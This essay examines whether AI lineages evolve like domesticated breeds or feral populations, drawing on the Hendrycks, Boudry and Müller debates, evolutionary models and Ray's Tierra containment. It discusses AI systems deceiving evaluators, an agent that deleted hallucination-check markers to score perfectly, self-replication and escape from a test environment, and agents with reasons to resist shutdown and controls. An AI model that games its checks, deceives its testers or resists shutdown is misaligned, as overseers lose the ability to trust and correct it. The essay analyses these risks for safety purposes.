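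*TerraLingua* (2026) comes closer to combining the two. Its agents live on a grid, know how much energy and lifetime they have left, and pass on their personality traits, with mutations, to their offspring. One agent stole energy from a neighbour, and the neighbour took some back and said it was acting in self-defence. This happened within the first few steps of the run, before selection could have changed the population, so the model could probably already do this.

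## Is breeding AI more like domestication or natural selection?

Pilgrim and colleagues' market experiment addresses a dispute about what selection will do to AI systems. Some researchers expect AI systems to evolve selfish behaviour, as wild organisms do. Others reply that people decide which AI systems to copy, as breeders decide which dogs to mate, and will pick the useful and obedient ones.

### Hendrycks's argument

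Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for selfish AI in 2023. In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) reduces it to three steps:

1. Natural selection produces selfish behaviour.
2. It may become a dominant force in how AI develops.
3. AI agents will therefore tend to be selfish, which will weaken human control over them.

He expects self-preservation, deception and power-seeking to spread because each of them helps an AI system's information get copied.

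AI systems easily meet Lewontin's three conditions for selection. They come in many versions, developers build new versions from old ones, and some versions have more successors than others. It is harder to say whether selection will dominate their development, and the third step of the argument leaves out the "may" that qualifies the second.

The first step in Hendrycks's argument is the doubtful one. Selection favours whatever leads to more copies, which in the market that charged for tokens was staying silent. In Dawkins's sense, a variant is selfish if it does whatever gets it copied, and that could include shutting down when asked. To conclude that AI agents will resist control, Hendrycks needs the further premise that variants that work against people get copied more than variants that serve them.

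### Breeders and ecosystems

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reject that premise in *The Selfish Machine* (2025). They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces, which places populations by how closely they resemble the clearest cases of natural selection. The more an intelligent agent plans and directs the process, the further a population is from those cases. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

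1. What evolves depends on which traits get a system copied.
2. People decide which AI systems to copy, and they can think ahead.
3. People want traits such as docility, obedience and non-aggression.
4. Selection will therefore favour those traits for as long as people keep deciding.

Boudry and Friederich accept that this process meets the minimal definition of natural selection. Domestication and natural selection are not strict alternatives. The philosopher Robert Brandon, quoted in *The causes of COVID-19*, calls artificial selection one type of natural selection. The dispute is about whose preferences determine what gets selected.

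In April 2026, the journal *PNAS* published *Evolvable AI*, a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, whose robots had competed for a charging station in the 1990s. *Evolvable AI* warns of a new "major transition" in evolution, in which AI would replace or dominate humans. Biologists use the term for changes as large as the origin of multicellular life. The abstract, which appears on The Living Library, also warns of a coevolutionary arms race, in which each side's improvements push the other to improve.

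The three authors distinguish two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. In the ecosystem scenario, AI systems reproduce in an open environment and selection arises without anyone imposing it. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry equates the first with domestication and the second with going feral. He notes that the breeder examples include techniques from current AI development, which improve system prompts or whole models by repeatedly varying them and selecting among the variants using benchmarks that people choose.

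Both sides regard these techniques as breeding, and both think uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous. They disagree about whether breeding can go wrong by itself and about how close AI is to the ecosystem scenario.

### Who controls reproduction?

In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry says that an animal is domesticated if people decide which individuals mate, and feral if it escapes and regains that choice. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated. He says dogs are gentle because people kill those that attack humans or prevent them from breeding. Pit bulls and rottweilers are exceptions, but they fit his argument because breeders selected them for aggression towards other animals.

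*The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"* traces the test of human control to societies that moved plants and animals between countries in the second half of the nineteenth century. Many modern definitions still use it. But in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that domestic species are simply those under human control. They argue that domestic species arose from a wider range of interactions with people, and that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from the rest.

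If they are right, control over reproduction is neither necessary nor sufficient for tameness. A partly domesticated cat can be friendly although nobody chose its parents, and a breeder with complete control can produce a dangerous dog. Evidence that people decide which AI systems to copy therefore supports Boudry and Friederich's second premise but not their third, which is about what people select for.

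Control over AI reproduction also comes in degrees. A company that keeps a model's weights on its own computers decides how many copies run. If it publishes the weights, other people can copy and alter them, and the company can no longer remove a bad variant everywhere. Those people are breeders too, so this is still domestication rather than natural selection, but with many breeders.

### Breeding for intelligence

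Müller and his co-authors think the comparison with farm animals fails because AI developers want different traits. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, animal breeders have selected for traits that do not affect people's ability to control reproduction. Giving more milk, for example, does not make a cow better at escaping. AI developers will select for greater cognitive ability, which could also make a system better at deceiving people and escaping their control.

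This is an argument about correlated traits, like the link between accuracy and token use in the market experiment. Suppose that capability and controllability each have a heritable variance of 1, and that their covariance is −0.3, so more capable variants tend to be somewhat harder to control. If breeders select on capability with strength $\beta_1$ and on controllability with strength $\beta_2$, the averages change in each generation by

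$$\Delta_{\text{capability}}=\beta_1-0.3\beta_2,\qquad \Delta_{\text{controllability}}=\beta_2-0.3\beta_1$$

If breeders select only for capability ($\beta_1=1$, $\beta_2=0$), controllability falls by 0.3 each time capability rises by 1. If they also select for controllability ($\beta_2=0.3$), controllability stays level and capability still rises by 0.91.

The numbers are invented, but they show what the argument depends on. A link between the two traits does not by itself take control away from the breeder, but it does mean the breeder must give up some utility to keep control. This is the trade-off between utility and controllability that the three authors mention in their later reply to Boudry. The size and even the sign of the covariance are empirical questions. The covariance might also grow as systems become more capable, and animal breeding offers no guide to that, because no breeder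 has had to deal with an animal that could outwit people.

Their other argument is that any imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that allow escape, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. This analogy assumes that the organisms copy themselves, which they don't do in the breeder scenario. A bacterium that survives the drug can multiply, but an AI variant that slips out of a laboratory gains no evolutionary advantage if it cannot make copies outside. But a variant can also evade a breeder's control without leaving, by passing a test it ought to fail, and the breeder then copies it.

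### Does the breeder see the trait or only a proxy?

Developers can select for controllability only if they can measure it. Boudry made his case in a *PNAS* letter, *Domesticated, not feral*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in July with *Reply to Boudry*, which says that evaluation of increasingly complex systems will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that developers will judge a system by what it does because they cannot read its intentions from its internal workings. Such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures.

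By a standard statistical rule, a system that passes all of $n$ independent tests could still have a true failure rate as high as about $3/n$, at 95 per cent confidence. After passing 3,000 tests, it might still fail once in 1,000 uses, or 1,000 times a day if people use it a million times a day.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry largely grants the point but denies that it separates AI from animals. For thousands of years, breeders selected dogs by looks and behaviour without knowing anything about genetics, and the dogs still became tame.

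Dog breeding suggests that selecting by behaviour can work, but dogs are an easier case than AI. Misjudging a puppy produces one bad dog, while a developer may run a million identical copies of a misjudged model. Dogs also live with their owners for years, so the breeder sees them in the conditions that matter. Ofria judged his digital organisms by a brief test, and bred ones that behaved differently during it.

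A more recent case involves the Darwin Gödel Machine, the archive of coding agents that edit their own code. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) recounts that the machine's developers used markers in each agent's log to check for hallucinated tool use, in which an agent claims to have run a tool that it never ran. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers, without fixing the hallucinations.

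A good test reduces this risk but need not remove it. Suppose that test scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the trait a breeder wants. If everything is on a standard scale, one can write

$$\text{score}=0.8\times\text{wanted trait}+0.6\times\text{everything else}$$

where "everything else" is unrelated to the wanted trait. If all of it is heritable, selection that raises the average score by 1 raises the wanted trait by 0.8 and everything else by 0.6. Some of the rest may be harmless, such as a pleasant writing style, but it may also include a talent for hiding faults.

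Eicher (2026) found something similar in simulations of evolving AI models. Even with a correlation of 0.8 between models' test scores and their true value, deceptive beliefs could spread through the whole population. Deception fell significantly, without a loss of alignment, only when Eicher combined mutation with improving evaluators and adaptive tests. This supports the warning in Müller et al. that breeding can go wrong. It also suggests that a breeder who keeps revising the tests can do better, as Ofria did when he began tracking whole lineages.

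### Is it deception if nothing is at stake?

Boudry's deeper objection to talk of deceptive AI starts from biology, where, he argues, deception helps the deceiver survive or reproduce. A moth with false eyes on its wings has no idea what it is doing, but the genes for those eyes become more common because the eyes fool predators. He thinks a deployed language model gains no such benefit, because its future copies do not depend on whether it fools anyone. In his view, it only reproduces the appearance of deception from human writing. He quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who points out that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems that struggle to survive.

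Boudry is right about a single running copy, because deleting it usually destroys nothing heritable, but he is wrong about the variant as a whole. If a model's misleading answers persuade developers to keep it, build on it or release it, the deception leads to more copies of its weights or design. This is the same feedback loop as in the moth, with the developer in place of the predator. It is most likely to operate before deployment, when developers are choosing between variants, but Boudry's claim covers only models already deployed.

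He also separates two meanings of "goal". An evolved creature brings its drives to every situation and has a strong impulse to preserve itself, while a programmed system has a narrow target and sits idle until someone asks it something. The second description fits a chatbot better than long-running agents such as OpenLife's. But these agents don't necessarily have drives of their own, since people started them and wrote their instructions.

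Heylighen explains why a drive for self-preservation would need a history of selection for survival. A living thing constantly rebuilds its own parts, a process biologists call autopoiesis, and dies if it stops. Natural selection therefore favoured organisms that worked to keep the process going. A river also depends on a steady flow, but gravity supplies it, and a river that is drying up does nothing to find more water. A language model is like the river in this respect, because people supply its electricity and make its copies.

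An agent that had to find its own computing power and copy itself would be much more like an organism. Boudry accepts that selection among such agents in the wild could produce unified systems with a self-preservation instinct, though he expects this to take millions of generations.

### Can copies spread without the breeder?

*Reply to Boudry* describes how an AI system could move from one scenario to the other. A system that can deceive people gains leverage over them, which can extend its abilities. If it becomes able to make copies of itself with heritable differences, it has entered the ecosystem scenario. As evidence that this is possible, the paper cites two experiments. In one, AI systems replicated themselves without being explicitly prompted to. In the other, they made unauthorised copies of themselves by finding and exploiting weaknesses in other computers.

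Müller and colleagues say that evolution did not produce these abilities. Their experiments support the narrower claim that a system could copy itself if it got out. Creeper could also copy itself in 1971, but no population evolved from it. For a population to evolve, the copies would need computers to run on, differences that they pass to their own copies, and enough time before someone removes them.

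One reader of Boudry's essay objected that the line between domesticated and feral AI had already collapsed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. The incident is strong evidence that a developer can lose control of its agents, but it would be evidence of feral evolution only if altered copies had gone on reproducing afterwards.

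Domestic animals that escape human control still have to adapt to life in the wild. *What do we owe feral animals?* defines feral animals as descendants of domestic animals that live in the wild and reproduce without deliberate human oversight or support. According to *Getting Back to Nature*, domestication can leave animals and plants less able to thrive in nature, yet many have established themselves there. Feral animals can also return to domestic life. People sometimes tame feral cats and horses, whose offspring grow up as ordinary domestic animals.

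This evidence partly counts against both sides. Boudry stresses that AI systems have always been fully domesticated, whereas the virus that causes COVID-19 came from a lineage that had been under selection in the wild for hundreds of millions of years. This difference is a reason to expect escaped AI systems to do badly at first, but it does not show that they would all die out, because feral animals also started out domesticated. Goats and pigs, however, could already feed themselves and mate when they escaped. Today's AI systems depend on people for hardware, electricity and usually copying, so they are further from surviving on their own.

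Boudry also takes some comfort from nature, writing that parasites almost never wipe out their hosts and that viruses often become less lethal. That restraint depends on the parasite needing its host, so it would apply to a lineage of AI agents only while the agents needed people to keep their computers running. Boudry does not rely on it, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

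The reply also cites the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty does not justify delaying measures against serious harm. Boudry answers that the principle leaves out what society loses by refusing a technology, and gives nuclear power and genetically modified crops as examples. Both arguments are about how to act without knowing which scenario is coming, so neither helps decide whether AI evolution is more like domestication or natural selection.

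### When agents direct their own evolution

Boudry's estimate of millions of rounds assumes that change is slow. Müller and his co-authors expect AI to evolve much faster than organisms do, because AI systems can inherit what their predecessors learned and can improve by design instead of relying on chance mutations. Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao, both at MIT, quantified the difference.

In their model, each individual chooses between two actions, and in each generation only one of the actions allows it to reproduce. The first action succeeds with probability $p$. If all members of a lineage choose it with probability $f$, the lineage grows fastest when $f=p$. One that always chose the first action would die out the first time the second one succeeded. The growth that a lineage loses by choosing with the wrong probability is

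$$R_p(f)=p\log\frac{p}{f}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

Lo and Zhao then suppose that the environment changes, so that $p$ rises from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that suits the new environment. They simulate how long the population takes to remove 99 per cent of its lost growth:

| Kind of evolution | How the population can improve | Generations needed, on average |
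|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | The well-suited lineage outgrows the other | 145 |
| Lamarckian | The other lineage also learns, closing 10% of its remaining gap per generation, and passes this on | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | Before learning, it also tries a variant that closes up to half of the gap | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | The same, but it keeps the best of ten | 3.9 |

The Darwinian population is slow mainly because the well-suited lineage starts out very rare and has to take over. The other populations don't depend on that takeover.

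These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts for real systems. Every variant in the model moves in the right direction, whereas most mutations in Avida were harmful or neutral. In this example, learning beats natural selection in the long run only if it closes at least about 8 per cent of the gap in each generation.

Boudry and Friederich treat evolution as less Darwinian, and so less worrying, the more an intelligent agent directs it. This framework has difficulty with agents that direct their own evolution, because the process then moves further from blind selection while people lose control of it. Domestication is reassuring because people direct it with human interests in mind, not merely because an intelligent agent directs it. Farmer and Belin anticipated in the early 1990s that control over the evolution of artificial organisms might pass to the organisms themselves.

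In Lo and Zhao's model, the agent sets how many variants to try, and an external evaluator selects the best one. They also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. Suppose it aims for 0.55 when the right value is 0.6. With the settings in the table and one variant per generation, the agent's loss, as measured by the evaluator, has a long-run half-life of less than one generation. Trying more variants moves the agent toward 0.55 faster.

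The population still recovers, because the lineage that behaves correctly keeps growing a little faster. But the formula in the paper implies that the population's remaining loss halves only about every 68 generations. The recovery also depends on the model using one number for both the behaviour that people want and the behaviour that reproduces best, and outside the model the two may differ. In Ofria's population, natural selection favoured exactly the fast copying that he wanted to prevent, so it would not have corrected the problem he saw.

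### Harm without selfishness

In this model, an agent that heads for the wrong target has no selfish motive. It does what its evaluator rewards, and the evaluator is wrong. So even if Boudry and Friederich are right that breeding won't produce selfish AI, it could still produce harmful AI.

Müller and his co-authors point out that the rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals without any intelligence. They also argue that AI systems and people depend on some of the same resources, so an efficient self-replicating system would eventually divert things that people need, whatever its goals. Boudry similarly says that viruses can do plenty of damage without any intent to kill. *Instrumental succession* also warns against assuming that advanced AI will behave like an evolved organism, but the danger it describes is a gradual transfer of agency from people to AI systems.

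*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examines agents that improve through their own experience and finds that this process can make them less safe, even when they run on leading language models. The paper calls this "misevolution" and cannot yet offer a single way to evaluate every kind of self-evolving agent. The finding suggests that starting with a well-behaved model is not enough to keep an agent safe. It isn't evidence that agents become selfish, since an agent can drift into unsafe habits because they help it finish its tasks.

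Selfishness would still make a harmful trait more dangerous. A breeder who discovers such a trait in a lineage indifferent to its own survival can stop copying that lineage. If the lineage had also evolved to resist removal, the breeder might discover the trait too late to remove it.

### Which observations would count for each side?

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, think the distinction between breeders and ecosystems needs measurable criteria. They would ask of any AI system, "Can this system become a lineage?", and would check five properties:

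- It can create copies or new instances of itself.
- Prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- Something alters them, such as rewriting, fine-tuning or merging.
- Something favours some versions over others, such as a benchmark, a market or a deletion rule.
- It can act on the outside world, for example through a browser or a cloud account.

These properties show whether a system could evolve, but not under whose control. A system could have all five while people still chose every version that survived. Telling domestication from natural selection requires following a population over time:

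| What to observe | Result that would favour Boudry and Friederich | Result that would favour Müller and his co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability, in a lineage that breeders select for capability | It stays level or rises | It falls, even though the breeders also select for it |
| The difference between behaviour in the breeder's tests and in ordinary use | It stays about the same over the generations | It grows |
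| Copies that run without permission | They stop once people withdraw support | They multiply and pass on changes |
| Early and late unauthorised copies, facing the same removal tool | Both are equally easy to remove | The later ones are harder to remove |

The first two comparisons need tests that are not used for selection, because a lineage may have adapted to those that are. Researchers could make both comparisons in a closed environment with prompts as the inherited material, as in the market experiment. For the last comparison, they could use the method of Wagner and colleagues, who put the same predators among prey from earlier and later in a run.

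One model that refuses to shut down, or one agent that escapes, would not settle the question, because training or the wording of a prompt could cause either. A rise in evasive behaviour over several generations would also be inconclusive without a comparison population in which the software copies variants at random. Rewriting the prompts could raise evasion even without selection, as it may have raised accuracy in the market experiment.

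## Why give a machine something to lose, and how could its evolution be contained?

Breeders can select AI systems for useful work without putting the systems' existence at risk. Some philosophers and scientists still want machines that can be harmed, because they doubt that a machine with nothing to lose can care about anything.

### Why might a machine need to be vulnerable?

The argument for giving a machine something to lose draws on the enactive view of the mind, which holds that minds grow out of the activity by which living things keep themselves alive. The philosopher Hans Jonas laid the groundwork for this view in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). An organism, unlike a stone, lasts only while it keeps rebuilding itself, so food and poison matter to it. A guided missile also corrects its course towards a target, but a miss matters only to the people who fired it.

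The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo applied this reasoning to robots in 2003. He argued that a robot can behave as if it had a purpose without having one of its own, because its existence does not depend on what it does. Enactive writers call such dependence precariousness. Most robots that seek energy lack it. A starving animal's body breaks down, but a robot with a flat battery stays intact until someone recharges it.

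In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) propose robots that regulate their own vulnerable bodies, as living things do through homeostasis, which keeps the body's internal states within limits compatible with life. Such a robot would have self-preservation as a "meta-goal". Man and Damasio expect it to work better across a range of environments and to have something equivalent to feelings, which would help it judge its own behaviour. The website Nerdist quotes them as saying that robots might benefit from acting as if they had feelings, even if they never had inner experience in the human sense.

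Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, define the terms more exactly. An agent is vulnerable if its surroundings can damage its sensors, its decision-making or its means of acting, making it harder for the agent to keep going. It is mortal if it can enter a state that it cannot leave and from which, according to its own model of the world, nobody will restore it.

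That last condition is a problem for software. A developer who keeps a backup can restart a deleted agent, so an agent that knew about the backup would have less to lose. Destroying the backups would make deletion permanent, but it would also give the agent more reason to resist it.

### A network that regulates its own learning

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested a simple version of the proposal on a neural network that recognised images, such as handwritten digits. During training, they repeatedly swapped the labels of two randomly chosen digits, so the network had to unlearn what it knew. How quickly a network changes in response to its errors depends on a number called the learning rate. Here, the digits 0 to 4 could lower the network's learning rate and the digits 5 to 9 could raise it. At regular intervals, typically every 100 images, the network went through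 these steps:

1. It identified the current digit and predicted how "ingesting" it would change the learning rate.
2. It simulated itself learning from its most recent images, once at the current rate and once at the new one.
3. If the new rate gave better accuracy, it took the digit and changed its rate. Otherwise it rejected the digit.

When the labels never changed, a network with a constant learning rate was slightly more accurate than one that regulated its own. When the researchers swapped a pair of labels every 100 images, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving. In runs that alternated between stable and changing labels, the self-regulating network raised its learning rate quickly when the labels began changing but did not lower it again once they were stable.

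These results support adjusting the learning rate as conditions change, but they provide little evidence about vulnerability. Man and colleagues did not compare their network with standard methods for adjusting the rate automatically. In their published pseudocode, the rate also changes in whatever direction the network predicted, even if it misread the digit. Misreading a digit therefore does not cause the harmful surprise that was supposed to give the network a stake in being right. A fair test would include a network that tries out new learning rates in the same way without needing to ingest anything.

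### Would such a machine let people switch it off?

Man and colleagues themselves ask what could go wrong with robots optimised for self-preservation. The obvious risk is that switching off a robot defeats its purpose if that purpose is to keep going. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with almost any goal would have some reason to protect themselves, because they cannot pursue that goal when switched off. A system can lose that reason once it finishes its task, but a robot whose task is to continue existing would always have it.

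The 2025 paper by Christov-Moore and colleagues makes the problem sharper. It argues that a mortal agent should maximise its empowerment, a measure of how much its actions can influence what happens next. The standard definition is

$$\text{empowerment}=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S')$$

where $I(A;S')$ is the information that the agent's actions $A$ carry about the resulting state $S'$, and the agent chooses its actions with whatever probabilities $p(a)$ make this largest. In a fully predictable world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about. An agent that can reach eight states has an empowerment of 3 bits. Once it is off, all its actions lead to the same state, so its empowerment is zero. The paper adds that such agents should also avoid paths that reduce their future options. Restricting an agent's permissions reduces its options too, so an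 agent of this kind would have a reason to resist controls as well as the off switch.

A machine that only regulates a need may have no such reason. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, if $D_t$ is the agent's distance from its target at time $t$, the agent's total reward over $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-D_T$$

A robot scored on its battery charge, with a target of 100 per cent, can gain at most 40 points if it starts at 60, however long it runs. While its charge is low, it has a reason to delay being switched off. Once fully charged, it gains nothing by running longer, so it loses nothing if someone switches it off. But if its designers score being off as a flat battery, it would lose 100 points and so have a reason to resist. The conflict therefore depends on how designers score being off, and Man and Damasio's meta-goal of self-preservation would make the machine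 treat it as a loss.

### Does vulnerability lead to empathy?

Supporters of vulnerable machines mainly reply that a machine with feelings could understand people's feelings. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue that AI needs to be both vulnerable and fully empathic to protect people, and that teaching it only to recognise and perform emotions encourages sociopathic behaviour. USC Dornsife, the college where Damasio works, adds in its account of the argument that personal pain and fear of death do not restrain AI. They do restrain people, partly because other people can punish them. A machine that feared being switched off might behave well to avoid it, but it would also have a reason to disable whoever controlled the switch.

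The 2025 paper describes a different way that care could develop. Agents that share a world can often achieve more together than alone, so an agent that plans far ahead has a reason to keep others able to act. It may even come to treat reliable partners as part of itself. But this kind of care depends on others being useful, so the machine has less reason to care about people if it comes to need them less.

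In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested whether simulated agents that look after themselves learn to help others. One agent, the Possessor, could either eat food or pass it to a Partner that had none of its own. At each step, an unfed agent with high energy had a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low energy. The run ended if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps.

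Possessors that regulated only their own energy rarely passed food, and letting them see the Partner's energy made no difference. They kept both agents going only when the researchers made the Partner's distance from its target part of their own:

$$D=D_{\text{Possessor}}+0.5\,D_{\text{Partner}}$$

On Yoshida and Man's scale, an agent's distance is about 2.9 greater when it is low than when it is high. Feeding a low Partner therefore improves a well-fed Possessor's total by about 1.5. The Possessor loses only about 0.3 on average by missing a meal, a tenth of 2.9, and it can eat at the next step.

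The experiment is evidence against the idea that vulnerability by itself produces care, and weaker evidence against the argument from shared futures. Both agents depended on the Partner's survival, since the run ended if the Partner failed, but a well-fed Possessor had nothing to gain from a longer run under this kind of reward.

The designers built in the Possessor's concern for the Partner, and they could have left out the Possessor's own energy and rewarded it only for the Partner's. A further test suggests one use for internal states. Possessors learned how their own outward expressions matched their energy, then used what they had learned to read the Partner's expressions. But this method assumes that both agents express themselves in the same way, which isn't true of a robot and a person.

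Even a machine with reliable concern for people might resist being switched off, because it could not help them afterwards.

### Four separate design choices

Arguments about machines with something to lose often fail to separate four design choices, each of which adds a different risk: whether a machine can run out of something it needs, whether it can sense this, whether it can reproduce, and whether survival decides which variants get copied.

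A machine that can run out of energy or money may stop when people need it, and it competes with people and other machines for whatever it uses. Its dependence on a limited supply also gives people a simple way to control it, because they can cut off the supply. This dependence alone does not make the machine defend itself.

A machine that senses the limit on its supplies can behave differently when they run low, as Floreano and Mondada's robot did. Developers who test such a machine only when it is well supplied could miss that behavior.

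Reproduction makes a machine harder to stop, because switching off one copy leaves the others running. Copies can do damage without changing, as when copies of the guessing game Animal filled a company's disks.

Machines selected by survival develop behaviour that nobody programmed, and every attempt to remove them favours variants that are harder to remove. This can happen without the machines noticing that they are being selected. Man and colleagues point out that simulated agents culled by a fitness function did not notice it.

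Several systems show that these properties can occur separately:

| System | What it can lose | Can it sense this? | Can it reproduce? | Does survival decide which variants get copied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man and colleagues' network | A good learning rate | Yes, by simulating itself | No | No |
| Language-model agents in Sugarscape | Energy | Yes | Yes | No, since the agents had no heritable differences |
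| Language-model agents in the market | Money | No | No, outside software copied their prompts | Yes, together with profit |
| Organisms in the original Tierra | Their place in memory | No | Yes | Yes |

Man and Damasio's argument concerns machines that can run out of something and sense when that is happening. It doesn't require the machines to reproduce, or developers to breed from the survivors. Ray (1995), in *A Computational Approach to Evolutionary Biology*, writes that evolution "never escapes from its ultimate imperative: self-replication". So if developers bred caring machines by selecting the survivors, the care would last only as long as it helped the machines get copied.

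Developers might also introduce selection without meaning to. If a company scraps the robots that break down and reuses the software from those that last, it is selecting for survival, even though no robot can reproduce.

### Ray's first plan

Ray had to think about reproduction and selection before he wrote any organisms. In *Artificial Life: The Quest for a New Creation*, the journalist Steven Levy (1992) describes Ray's first plan, from late 1989. Ray planned to evolve programs that were written in a real computer's own instructions and competed for space in its memory. He would run them on an isolated personal computer labelled "containment facility", with metal bars over the disk drive and the serial port.

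Levy points out that carelessness or sabotage could still have carried the programs to other computers, where selection would have favoured those hardest to eradicate. The Internet Worm, a program that could not evolve, had spread across the network a year earlier, in November 1988.

Ray took his plan to Los Alamos, where the artificial-life researchers Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer suggested that he simulate an imaginary computer inside the real one and write the organisms in a language that worked only there. In his account, Levy raises the danger of escape himself, and he reports that Langton and Farmer warned Ray not to expect too much, because mutations usually break programs.

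The imaginary computer, or virtual machine, helped with both problems. Its language could tolerate mutations better than real machine code, and the organisms were contained from the start because that language ran nowhere else. Ray thought the danger might never have arisen on a real machine, because its language might be too brittle to support much evolution.

When an organism's turn comes, the Tierra program reads one of the organism's instructions, looks up what it means and carries out the effect inside the soup. The real processor runs Tierra but never runs the organism directly, which the real computer handles as data, like the text of a letter.

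### A reserve for digital organisms

*A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (Ray, 1995) describes the plan for the network version of Tierra, in which organisms would evolve freely across a reserve of thousands of computers. Ray hoped this large, changing environment would set off the explosion of complexity that had not occurred on a single computer.

His safety argument depends on keeping the evolving organisms separate from the software that runs them, which does not evolve. An organism could move only between computers whose owners had installed Tierra. The *Network Tierra FAQ* explains that if an organism requested any other network address, the software would substitute the closest address of a participating computer. Organisms also could not access the disk or any memory outside their own soup.

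Ray compares Tierra to a mail program. He writes that people are beyond control and sometimes malicious, but their messages cause no problems on the network because they are only data. However, data is harmless only if the program that handles it has no flaw that lets outsiders run commands. The Internet Worm had spread partly through such a flaw in a widely used mail program, so the comparison was already doubtful in 1995.

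Ray also planned to limit how much each organism could communicate. If traffic was still too heavy, he planned to penalise organisms for using the network so that they would evolve to use it less. Unlike a fixed limit, which holds whatever evolves, a penalty works through selection, so it would also favour organisms that found a way to use the network without being penalised.

Sun Microsystems hired the security expert Tsutomu Shimomura to review the project. Ray (1995) reports in *Security* that, at a workshop on Tierra, Shimomura distinguished between what people want a system to do, what they think it does and what it really does. Ray had set up a test network for him to probe, but according to *A network experiment*, Shimomura did not want to do so during the workshop.

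The participants unanimously dismissed the fear that organisms would escape and run wild. They worried more that someone might design an organism that competed well in the reserve while secretly doing a computation, such as breaking codes, on other people's machines. Ray replied that selection would remove either these organisms or their extra work, just as bananas planted in a rain forest die. Some participants thought a talented programmer could prevent this, and everyone agreed that an attacker could overcome selection by setting up fake computers that kept flooding the reserve with new copies.

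They also noticed that the virtual machine, which controlled what organisms could do to the computers, still let information about the computers' owners through. The reports that organisms read about other computers included Tierra's speed there, which depended on whether the owner was using the computer. The *Proposal* says that organisms would have no way to sense real machines, but they could sense the machines indirectly through this speed. Ray expected organisms to migrate around the planet each day to stay where people were asleep.

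### From the reserve to useful work

Ray meant for some organisms to leave the reserve. His *Proposal* describes "digital naturalists" who would look for organisms with useful abilities, capture some and breed them for better performance and less "unruly wild behavior". Before users received an organism, breeders would probably neuter it so that it could not reproduce. It would also run without mutation, so it could not evolve on the user's computer.

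Neutering prevents reproduction and further selection, but it leaves in place any habits that helped an organism survive over thousands of generations in the reserve. Ray thought that users would not need to check the code. He writes that a dog's owner cannot inspect its neural circuitry either, but can see whether it barks at strangers and is friendly to the family. Ofria's organisms show the weakness of judging by behavior, since they behaved one way in his test and another way outside it.

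Ray also suggested translating the finished organism into real machine code to make it run faster. This would remove the barrier that had made it harmless data, so users would have to rely on the neutering, the breeders' tests and whatever limits the real computer imposed.

An organism can become dangerous even without translation, because useful work often requires outside access. Ray thought the most obvious use for organisms from the reserve would be as autonomous agents on the network. If an agent inside a virtual machine can send messages or spend money, the virtual machine will carry out its harmful requests along with the rest. People's protection then depends on which actions are permitted and how each one is checked. An agent that only gives advice can also affect the outside world if people follow the advice.

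Another advantage of Tierra is that a stolen organism is useless to anyone without Tierra. A language-model agent's prompt, by contrast, is ordinary text that will often work on another company's model, so keeping the agent in a virtual machine does not stop the prompt, its heritable part, from spreading if the agent can send text out.

As in Tierra, the software that copies such agents, supplies their resources and switches them off should not evolve with them, and they should have no way to edit it. Ray's plan for neutering suggests a second principle, which is to remove an agent's ability to reproduce before giving it access to the outside world. An agent with badly chosen permissions could still do harm, but together these principles keep it from producing harmful descendants.
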